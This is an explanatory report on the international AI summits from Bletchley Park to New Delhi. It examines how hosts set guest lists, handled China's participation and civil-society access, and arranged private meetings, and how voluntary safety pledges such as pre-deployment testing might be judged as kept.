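# International AI summits: how invitations, private meetings and declarations shaped their commitments, and whether the pledges were kept

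## What are the AI summits, and what could a summit's format change?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss artificial intelligence, and where governments endorse a joint text about it. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland is to host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff, so each host has built its event more or less from scratch.

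| Summit | Host | Stated theme | Attendance | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safe development of frontier AI | About 100 people | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | About 30 governments; leaders met by video | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
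| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at the close |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | About 300,000 people | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
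| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Not yet known | None yet | None yet |

The summits' attendance figures count different things. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people, while France let in ten times as many, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 300,000 in New Delhi were mostly visitors to an event that *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants from Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

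The reported number of endorsers also varies by source and date. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gives 60 for the Paris declaration on the closing day, while CSIS gives 61. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the New Delhi total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, so governments can evidently add their names after the leaders have left.

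The summits' subject changed along with their size. Britain convened the Bletchley summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Seoul summit kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. By the New Delhi summit, the main subject was spreading the use of AI and its benefits.

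### How a summit works

Officials finish most of a summit's negotiating before the leaders arrive. Each head of government relies on a sherpa, a personal representative who prepares the meeting and agrees its results in advance with the other governments' sherpas.

The Paris summit shows that a statement's text can be ready days before a summit opens. The EU's member states voted in writing to let the European Commission endorse the statement, and the vote closed on 6 February, four days before the summit, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy voted yes but reserved its position on joining the statement's main practical initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details. On 7 February officials circulated the text again, as the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and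 the Planet* (2025). This version begins with participants from "XX countries", leaving the number to be filled in. Its passage on AI and energy is already in the past tense, with the words "We have discussed, at a Summit for the first time", although the summit was still three days away. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published has the same sentence on the summit's guiding principles, including a missing apostrophe.

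The leaders' part is short. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists one leaders' session on the first day, after a reception, and a two-part ministers' session on the second.

Governments and companies also use the summits to make announcements they have prepared separately from the joint text. In the week before Bletchley, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks). The government told the UK Parliament that it had also used the run-up to press leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. In Paris, France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments, and the European Commission added €50 billion to a €150 billion private pledge. In New Delhi, the United States promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and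 models. None of these needed any other government's consent, so they are poor evidence of international agreement, though journalists covering a summit tend not to distinguish such announcements from what governments agreed together.

A summit declaration is a joint text that governments endorse and that has no legal force. The EU voted on the Paris statement under the heading "NBI", for non-binding instrument. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Companies' voluntary commitments are likewise public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them, so any pressure to keep them must come from reputation, a later law that copies them, or the prospect of facing the same people at the next meeting.

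### What the host decides

Most international meetings inherit their rules. Governments signed the UN climate convention, which created the secretariat that now organises the annual climate conferences. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI summits began before there was any institution to run them. An AI summit host therefore inherits only a few precedents, whereas a G7 presidency inherits a settled membership and a known rotation.

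That leaves the host much to decide. It draws up the guest list, which included 28 governments (counting the EU) for Bletchley and about 90 countries for Paris. It also sets the agenda, and Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. France, for instance, chose five themes and ran preparatory groups on them from the summer of 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* puts the number of participants at more than 800. The host also decides which sessions the public and press may see. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a critical briefing from the AI Now Institute (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), describes the summits up to Paris as mostly invitation-only, with the second day consistently closed to all but governments, companies and very few civil-society groups.

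The host also arranges the venue, the group photograph and the order of speakers, though its power here has limits. In Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke directly after US vice-president JD Vance, who left without hearing her. The word "staging" can cover all of these choices, from the guest list to the seating.

Even the choice of the next host is improvised. Britain used the Bletchley summit to arrange the next two, in Seoul and Paris. Switzerland volunteered, worked on its plans with India, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. The host also pays for the summit. The Swiss government estimates the cost of the main event in Geneva at about 6 million Swiss francs. It has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes.

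A permanent secretariat would keep records and, more importantly, track who had done what they promised. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up to the earlier memo, found that the series still had host-driven agendas and "an ad hoc secretariat", although it now had hosts lined up through 2028. Each host's civil servants start again, and nobody has the standing job of checking the last summit's promises.

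### Four hypotheses about format

If hosts decide this much, their decisions might explain a good part of what summits produce. Those decisions could plausibly affect the results in four ways, all of which are only hypotheses for now.

Every government whose name will appear on a text can object to its wording, so inviting more governments should produce a vaguer text. That is the usual argument for small meetings, and CSIS judged that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much more difficult. The usual argument against them is that people outside have little reason to respect what a small club decides. Seoul does not fit the simple argument for small meetings well, because the more specific of its two texts came from the larger group. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).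 Twenty-seven countries and the EU named AI help with chemical or biological weapons as a severe risk and planned to work out risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which someone must act. The text signed by the eleven leaders is more general. Perhaps ministers and their officials had more room for detail than leaders did. Or perhaps it matters which governments are present, since China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but put its name to neither Seoul text.

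A summit's fixed date might matter as much as who attends. Officials can leave a question open for years, but not if their prime minister is due to speak on a set date. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, setting out how they would measure and limit severe risks from their models. Ministers set themselves the same deadline for proposals on thresholds. In a memo, Velasco and colleagues call the regular rhythm of summits "essential" for turning early discussions into firm commitments. That is a strong claim from a sympathetic source, since organisers of the earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. The memo also came out before Paris, too early to tell how the deadline had worked.

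It is hard to test whether summit deadlines force governments to make decisions. If announcements cluster in the week before a summit, the date may have forced those decisions, or governments may have saved up decisions they had already made. Cases where plans changed because a summit was coming are better evidence. The gaps between summits offer another check, since they have grown from about six and a half months to nearly nine, then twelve, and will be sixteen before Geneva. If deadlines do force decisions, longer gaps should weaken the effect. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, thought that a gap of six to nine months might suit the speed of AI progress but would be hard to sustain with heads of government attending.

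Summits also give participants informal access to leaders and officials, meaning contact outside the published programme. This includes dinners, closed sessions and bilaterals, which are meetings between two governments or between a government and a company. Such access can be expected to produce results because negotiators can float a concession in private without facing public consequences if the other side refuses. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The meeting produced a separate text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

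Dennis and colleagues think this mixing of governments with the people who build the technology makes the series uniquely useful. Deshmukh and colleagues think it is a large part of the problem, because the public and its advocates are absent when the terms take shape. Both think private access matters, but they disagree about who benefits more. Private access is also the hardest route to check, because private talks leave few records, and even when a deal follows a known meeting, the sherpas may have settled it weeks before.

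Finally, a summit can make commitments more public. A leader who refuses to sign a declaration is easy to notice at a signing, and a company should find it more embarrassing to drop a promise made in front of twenty governments than one made in a blog post. At Seoul, the hosts asked some participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises. Dennis and colleagues hoped that regular updates from companies at each summit would become a form of public scrutiny.

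Paris gives reason for doubt on both counts. The news was mostly about the two governments that declined to sign, the United States and the United Kingdom, but that attention could benefit a government whose supporters dislike international rules. CSIS found that many companies had complied with their Seoul commitments by then, but that none of them presented its framework at the summit. They used the stage to talk about innovation and new products. Public display may even encourage empty promises, because companies are applauded on the day, months before any checking. Deshmukh and colleagues warn of a similar problem, an "illusion of progress" under which companies carry on as before.

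All four hypotheses are hard to test because there have been only four summits, and format and politics changed together. Between Seoul and Paris, the number of countries taking part roughly tripled, from about 30 to over 100, the theme broadened from safety to nearly everything, and a new American administration took office with a different view of AI. The change in format and the change in American policy could explain a weaker result in Paris equally well. Separating their effects requires cases where only one of them changed, which is a good reason to look at older summit series on other subjects.

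### Three tests of a pledge

It also requires some agreement on what counts as keeping a promise, because a signatory can formally keep one without following it in practice. The three tests are delivery (whether the promised thing appeared), quality (whether it contains what the signatory promised) and conduct (whether the signatory acts on it).

At a summit, the chief executive of an invented company, Larkspur AI, promises to publish by 1 March a policy that names the level of risk at which the company will hold back a model. If a policy is on Larkspur's website on 1 March, the company has delivered. If the document contains four pages on the importance of caution but no risk level, Larkspur passes on delivery and fails on quality. The policy might instead set a clear threshold and a test for it. If a new model then exceeds the threshold in August, when a rival is about to launch, and Larkspur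 releases it anyway, the company fails on conduct.

Evidence is scarcer for quality than for delivery, and scarcest for conduct. Anyone with a browser can check delivery. Judging quality takes expertise, and careful readers may disagree. Outsiders often can't observe conduct; Larkspur, for example, ran the August tests itself and may never publish them. Until a model comes near the threshold, there is also no conduct to judge.

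## Who is invited, and who decides?

Hosts are free to set the guest list, and their choices have ranged widely, from Britain's small invited meeting to India's open event. If small and open meetings produce different kinds of agreement, it matters who got into each summit and on what grounds.

### Britain's hundred guests

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, led the preparations for Bletchley. In early October 2023 Clifford announced on X that there would be about 100 attendees. They would be cabinet ministers, chief executives of companies building frontier AI, academics, and people from international civil society, such as charities and campaign groups. This meant "very tough choices about invitations", he wrote in a post reported by DIGIT, a technology news site. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about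 100 attendees'* (2023), he said the number was low because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, unlike the UN climate conferences.

Clifford wanted the companies building the most powerful models to attend because the summit was about the risks of those models. Some worried that big companies would use the summit to "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller rivals. According to Tech Monitor, Clifford responded that companies with potentially dangerous systems ought to face more scrutiny, and that companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. This is a reasonable argument for seeing an invitation more as scrutiny than as a privilege, but the invited companies also get two days with ministers, which their smaller rivals do not.

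The public could not see how Britain had applied these criteria until the government published its list of attendees on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Nine days before the summit, Byline Times (2023) had complained that there was no such list and seemingly no way to get one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides Britain, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven international organisations. That makes 120 bodies, so attendance probably exceeded the limit of 100 people. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* put the turnout at about 150.

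The company list was also broader than Clifford's criterion. It included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also Darktrace (a British cybersecurity firm), Helsing (a German defence start-up), Salesforce and Sony, which were not known for building frontier models. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. UKTN counted 16 start-ups and scale-ups among the 34 technology companies, though these were mostly older and larger ones. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, had told Tech Monitor that the summit would lose important expertise if it excluded prominent start-ups, and the final list partly met that objection.

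Even the official list is an imperfect record of attendance, because it shows who had confirmed, not who came. It includes New Zealand and leaves out Chile, yet Chile endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and New Zealand did not. An MP later asked for the attendees' names. In January 2024 the government was still promising a fuller list "in due course" and said it was following data-protection procedures in the meantime, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

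The guests from poorer countries were mainly officials. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all sent governments, but only two of the 46 academic and civil society bodies came from Africa or Latin America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, blamed this on an opaque process in which guests from outside government learned of their places a month or less before the event. British visas took three weeks on average at the time, so late invitations made it harder for people who needed visas to attend, whether or not the organisers intended it.

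### China at Bletchley

China's invitation caused the most argument. Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him urging him to reconsider it and work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Other Conservatives criticised it too. Sunak defended the decision in a speech on 26 October, saying that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, supported him in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that rules without China's signature would not be truly global, and that leaving China out would not slow its AI development. He presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent first.

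China's participation on the first day was fully public. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Two weeks earlier, her department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip restrictions. The Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China then endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States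 and the EU.

China no longer seemed to be present on the second day. Sunak chaired a closed meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" senior representatives, and the UK government listed ten countries and the EU as participants. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak at his press conference why China had been left out, he did not answer directly, but said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged.

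The next day the Chinese science ministry said Wu had been there. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) was the first to report this. When Reuters asked why Wu had not appeared in the day's public events, the ministry referred the question to the British organisers. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

Reuters offered several possible reasons for the silence:

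- Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that China's presence might not be appropriate in sessions for like-minded countries.
- Britain may have wanted to show a united front, since China did not back that day's agreement on testing models.
- Wu was junior to the other participants, so protocol may have kept him out of the photograph.

All three explanations could be true, but they explain the photograph better than Britain's continued silence after China had spoken. Domestic politics is a likelier reason for the silence, since MPs who disliked seeing China at the public session would have disliked its having a seat in the closed one even more.

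It is less certain which meeting Wu attended. The Chinese ministry described a ministerial meeting. Reuters took this to be the one that Sunak chaired, and Hall and Ray wrote a week later that Wu had been at the closed-door leaders' meetings. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, however, describes an invitation list for both summits under which China could attend only the ministers' meeting. The accounts would be consistent if Wu met with other ministers on the Thursday while the leaders met separately. In any case, Britain's record of the day omits China, which says it took part, and Britain did not dispute that claim when it came out. A host's published list is therefore weak evidence that someone was absent.

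Six months after Bletchley, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that China had taken part in person in the Seoul summit and had joined the ministers' discussion on safety. China appeared publicly at both summits but endorsed the Bletchley text and neither Seoul text, which suggests that Beijing cared more about what the texts contained than about how the host displayed its delegation.

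### Seoul's shorter list

According to CSIS, South Korea and Britain reused the Bletchley invitation list for Seoul. Velasco and colleagues write that the same 28 participants came, but the official lists show far fewer.

| Type of participant | Bletchley, as confirmed on 31 October 2023 | Seoul, as listed in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the hosts | 28 | 20 |
| International organisations, including the European Commission | 7 | 3 |
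| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Academic and civil society organisations | 46 | 9 |

Part of the fall in attendance was deliberate, because the hosts had always called Seoul a "mini summit". But a less prestigious event also draws fewer of the people it invites, and some chose not to come. Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported in April that the Canadian and Dutch governments would not attend and that the EU's three chief technology regulators were staying away. Canada appears on the final list, so at least one government changed its mind. Brazil was hosting a G20 event in the same week. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton declined because an injury made flying difficult, and Mozilla was saving its effort for the Paris summit.

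Governments could evidently endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement without attending. Eight endorsers are not on the UK government's list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. China is on the list but did not endorse the statement. The list may have gaps, but the Dutch had said beforehand that they would not attend, and Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* counted delegations from only 21 governments and organisations at the ministers' session, while the statement had 28 endorsers.

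The guest list for the leaders' session was more stable. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) names the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, exactly the governments that Britain had listed for the second day at Bletchley. Dowden's phrase about like-minded countries describes this group well, whereas choosing by technical capability would have put China near the top of the list. India, too, was a guest at the ministers' level at both summits but in neither leaders' group.

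### Paris and New Delhi open the doors

France kept the invitation system for its roughly 1,000 guests. According to Dennis and colleagues, they included heads of state, chief executives, think tank leaders, campaigners, researchers and artists. The organisers also put people from outside government on the steering committee and working groups that prepared the summit.

The French organisers prepared for China's attendance much earlier than Britain had. In May 2024, nine months before the summit, Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration confirming that China would take part. Anne Bouverot, one of the summit's leaders, went to Beijing that November to meet officials and academics. Dennis and colleagues thought this showed a good understanding of China's bureaucracy, which needs more notice than most. China endorsed the Paris statement. The early preparation may have helped, but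 the Paris text was also much less specific about dangerous capabilities than the Seoul text, which China had not endorsed.

New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. One Brookings account of the summit puts attendance at 300,000, but another Brookings article, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), gives 600,000 "recorded" participants. A count of entries over six days would include many people more than once, which may explain some of the difference. India also set up working groups and expert groups, and it accredited sessions and preparatory events run by other organisations. One of these, on AI governance, brought together more than 400 people. The government still decided, through accreditation, which outside sessions belonged to the official programme.

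Civil society could attend the summit, but not on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, with heads of state and senior executives present, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out at the summit that hers was the only all-women panel and that the organisers had put it in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

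Nelson also criticised the dates. The summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, across Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made it hard for many people in China and in Muslim communities to attend. Nobody has published figures on how many stayed away for that reason. China still endorsed the declaration, so any harm probably fell on researchers, companies and campaigners, who had to attend to be heard.

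### The complaint about civil society

Nelson had made a similar complaint in 2023, as had Chinasa Okolo, a researcher then at Brookings, who co-wrote the article on New Delhi. Both had attended the Bletchley summit and signed a protest about it.

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter criticising that summit. It was coordinated by Connected by Data (a campaign for public influence over data and AI), the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation. In Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, the campaigners objected that the summit was a "closed door event" that marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and that it concentrated on speculative dangers from frontier systems while people were already losing jobs or loans because of algorithms.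 The signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

The second protest came from guests at the summit, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). It has 12 signatories, seven organisations and five individuals, although Scientific American reported that 11 attending organisations had signed it. The signatories asked for enforceable regulation of the harms that existing AI systems cause, independent testing on terms set by regulators and researchers, and more voices from outside the richest countries. They admitted that they were only "a limited few" because Britain had invited such a small part of civil society.

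By headcount, the guest list does little to support these complaints. It had 46 academic and civil society bodies, more than the number of companies, and included two signatories of the October letter, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla. The make-up of the 46 gives the critics more support. Most were universities, research institutes and think tanks, several of which specialised in extreme risks, and none was a trade union. Seoul's list had no union either, and only half as many academic and civil society bodies as companies. After Seoul, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the problem had "not necessarily been remedied".

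Clifford, one of the British organisers, responded that frontier risk is a narrow subject and calls for a narrow guest list. The government added a programme of talks and fringe events before the summit, and published a summary of what it had heard on the same day as the guest list. Martin conceded that the right people were "of course not" all present, because the necessary conversation involves far more than 100 people. But he thought the range of expert views was still wide, and that the realistic alternative was no summit.

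Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, objected to the narrow list, telling Tech Monitor that governments and companies do not know enough to identify the harms by themselves. The two sides disagree about what the summit was for. If the purpose was to learn about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, a handful of laboratories held most of the information. If it was to decide which harms governments should deal with first, those laboratories had no special authority and an obvious interest in the answer.

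Each extra government makes a text harder to agree, which is a practical reason to keep a summit small. This reason also applies less to campaigners. Union officials and academics have no veto over the wording, so a host could invite 50 of them without adding a party to the negotiation. Space is limited, and leaders may speak less freely about security in front of people who campaign in public, but these are reasons to close a few sessions rather than the whole summit.

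Even Bletchley's closed day included some civil society representatives. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, spoke for a few minutes to the government leaders and chief executives on the second day. According to the text of *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told them that they risked entrenching the power of a few companies, and that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". India's organisers, by contrast, shut civil society out on the equivalent day of a far larger summit.

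### Did wider admission change the texts?

Hickok and colleagues, who come from digital-rights and policy organisations in several countries, studied the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi and concluded that broader participation had done little to connect outside discussions with decisions. They describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society groups to speak on panels but leave them out of setting the agenda. They judged that the French working groups had variable impact and that access to the main summit was restricted. They credit the New Delhi declaration with recognising cooperation between governments and other groups, and with its attention to access and locally useful AI, but fault it for falling short on human rights and having no means of tracking voluntary commitments.

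These authors want more access and ran their own event in New Delhi, so they are not neutral judges. Their conclusion is still plausible, because it matches what happened to the critics' demands. The 2023 communique called for enforceable rules, but all four declarations are non-binding. The demand to discuss present harms had more success, although this came in Seoul, where the critics had fewer seats, with nine academic and civil society bodies on the list. That summit added inclusivity to the agenda, and the eleven governments in its leaders' session promised to involve a wide range of groups in discussions about AI. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who had helped to organise the October letter, told Computer Weekly that the main gain in Seoul was a wider view of the risks, and he welcomed new British research grants on AI's effects on society. Public criticism from outside may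 have helped to broaden the agenda, but South Korea may equally have wanted this for its own reasons.

Hosting seems to have given governments much more influence than attending. India was outside the leaders' group for two summits, but as host in 2026 it put access to AI for poorer countries and national control over the technology at the centre of the declaration. Velasco and colleagues propose a core group for advanced AI and a separate, wider track for everything else. Governments would then dispute who belongs in the core group. The 16 members they suggest include China and India but no African or Latin American government.

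## What happens in the private meetings around a summit?

People who write about the summits tend to treat three different claims as one: that someone was in the room, that the others listened, and that the person changed the result. An attendance list or a photograph can show whether a person was present. Showing that the others listened requires some account of the conversation. Showing that the person changed the result requires the text or decision as it stood beforehand, and governments rarely publish drafts.

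Amba Kak spoke to the leaders at Bletchley for a few minutes and published her remarks. Her main subject was the growing power of a few companies, but the statement from that day's meeting doesn't mention it.

### The closed session at Bletchley

Sunak chaired that meeting on 2 November 2023. The leaders of the ten like-minded countries and the EU met industry leaders from the companies the UK government listed in the statement: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

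Six days later Clifford explained to MPs how Britain had chosen the companies, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). It invited seven because they had recently made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. It added Mistral, a French start-up, to represent open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt), and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Clifford said that all nine had signed up, evidently counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

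Clifford also said that the Chinese minister had been at a parallel meeting that Thursday, where ministers agreed to commission a scientific report on AI. Britain had planned a separate session for like-minded countries from early on, he said, and had no dispute with Beijing over testing. He said that Chinese and western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and that the tests would depend on governments with a long history of security cooperation.

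Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement". He said governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", as Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters. The published text is much weaker. The leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments recognised their increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen before and after a model's release. They also planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own ability to test, and to share results with other countries where this was safe.

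The statement gives developers a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, but it contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. It sets no dates and does not cover what should happen if a model does badly in a test. Formally, it is a chair's statement, meaning that Britain published its own account of what the session had concluded.

Clifford told the MPs that under the statement the companies "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". That commitment is hard to find in the text. He may have been describing an understanding that the participants reached alongside it, and he acknowledged that the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". The UK Government press release stayed closer to the wording, presenting the main gain as a shift in principle away from leaving judgements about a model's safety entirely to the company that built it.

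Much of the substance of the November agreement predated the session. Sunak had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) noted that he did not explain how the new agreement differed.

Detailed bargaining was also happening elsewhere. Clifford said that officials were still negotiating access agreements with those three companies in November, and that the documents were very complex because of the commercial, intellectual-property and security issues. Britain was asking to test models in the form the public would get, but not for the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It had also secured what Clifford called logging-free access, so that a company would not use the testers' prompts in later versions.

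On that evidence, the closed session added six companies and ten more governing parties, at the level of general principle, to an arrangement that Britain had already begun with three companies. This is a real addition, but Britain had obtained the first three promises without a summit.

It is much harder to establish who persuaded whom inside the room. Clifford declined to describe individual contributions, though he told the committee that the hardest questions across the summit were open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and how to treat countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it. Influence is also hard to infer from the published text. Britain invited Mistral as a voice for open models, but the testing statement does not mention open release. Mistral may have been pleased with the omission because it left its business alone, or the participants may have left open models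 out because they could not agree on them.

Guests from outside government and industry faced the same difficulty in person. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told TIME that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Kak was pleased, however, that the summit's scope seemed to have widened late in the preparations to include nearer-term risks. If critics caused that change, they did so before the summit and largely in public, through letters and press interviews.

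### Musk on stage, Harris across town

Musk had the most visible access of anyone at Bletchley. To close the summit, Sunak interviewed him for 50 minutes before an audience of business chiefs at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, according to The London Economic. Musk warned of humanoid robots that "can chase you anywhere". The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) quotes him predicting a point "where no job is needed". Sunak said he wanted Britain to have more of Silicon Valley's entrepreneurial culture, and critics called him out of touch for suggesting that people should be readier to give up regular pay to start companies.

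Musk attended, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spent most of an hour talking with him in public. No evidence connects the conversation to any decision. It took place at the end of the event, when the declaration and the testing statement already existed. The conversation gave Musk prominence and Sunak an audience, though some of the coverage was about his remarks on regular pay.

The United States made its own AI safety announcements during summit week. On the Monday, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the government when training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety-test results. On the Wednesday, while delegates were arriving at Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute in a speech in London. TIME wrote that the announcements threatened to overshadow Britain's claim to lead on AI safety. James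 Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, said the subject was about "sharing" and not "hoarding".

This followed a great deal of private contact. Clifford described weekly and then daily dealings with the White House and the US Commerce Department before the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official in Britain's technology department, spoke of good conversations with the Americans about the order. Both men saw a strong resemblance between the two countries' approaches, which is unsurprising given how often the two sides had been talking. The talks may plausibly have influenced the American institute, or American plans may have influenced the British ones, but the published record establishes only the contact and the timing.

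### Dinners and bilaterals in Paris

On paper, France gave its guests more informal access. On 10 February 2025, Macron hosted a meeting of European leaders and chief executives at the Élysée Palace, followed by a working dinner. The European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend* (2025), published three days earlier, lists both events but does not name the chief executives. It also lists planned bilateral meetings between Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and unnamed "AI business leaders".

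Most of what outsiders know about the dinner comes from two journalists. Sanger (2025), reporting for the press pool that travels with the American vice-president, recorded that Vance's motorcade reached the palace at 8:26 pm for an "informal working dinner". The other, Dominique Seux, was reportedly the only French journalist at the dinner. The Turkish outlet Harici, relaying The Telegraph in *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, reported that Seux saw Vance leave as the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began praising trade and the United Nations. Seux thought Vance had taken the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism".

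This account is one witness's interpretation of another man's motives, and it has been passed on twice. If it is right, Zhang attended and spoke, but the guest he most needed to reach walked out. Either way, the dinner is very unlikely to have affected the wording of the Paris statement, because the EU's vote on endorsing it had closed four days earlier.

The next day's bilateral meetings were slightly better documented. According to the pool reports, which Zakrzewski (2025) took over that afternoon, reporters entered a meeting between Vance and Modi to find the two men already discussing the previous night's dinner. At Vance's meeting with von der Leyen, she praised the optimistic part of his speech and did not mention how far apart their strategies were. Vance then told the reporters, "we'll have real conversation, so you guys have to leave". He was perhaps joking, but journalists at a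 bilateral do see only the courtesies at the start, and any bargaining happens after they leave.

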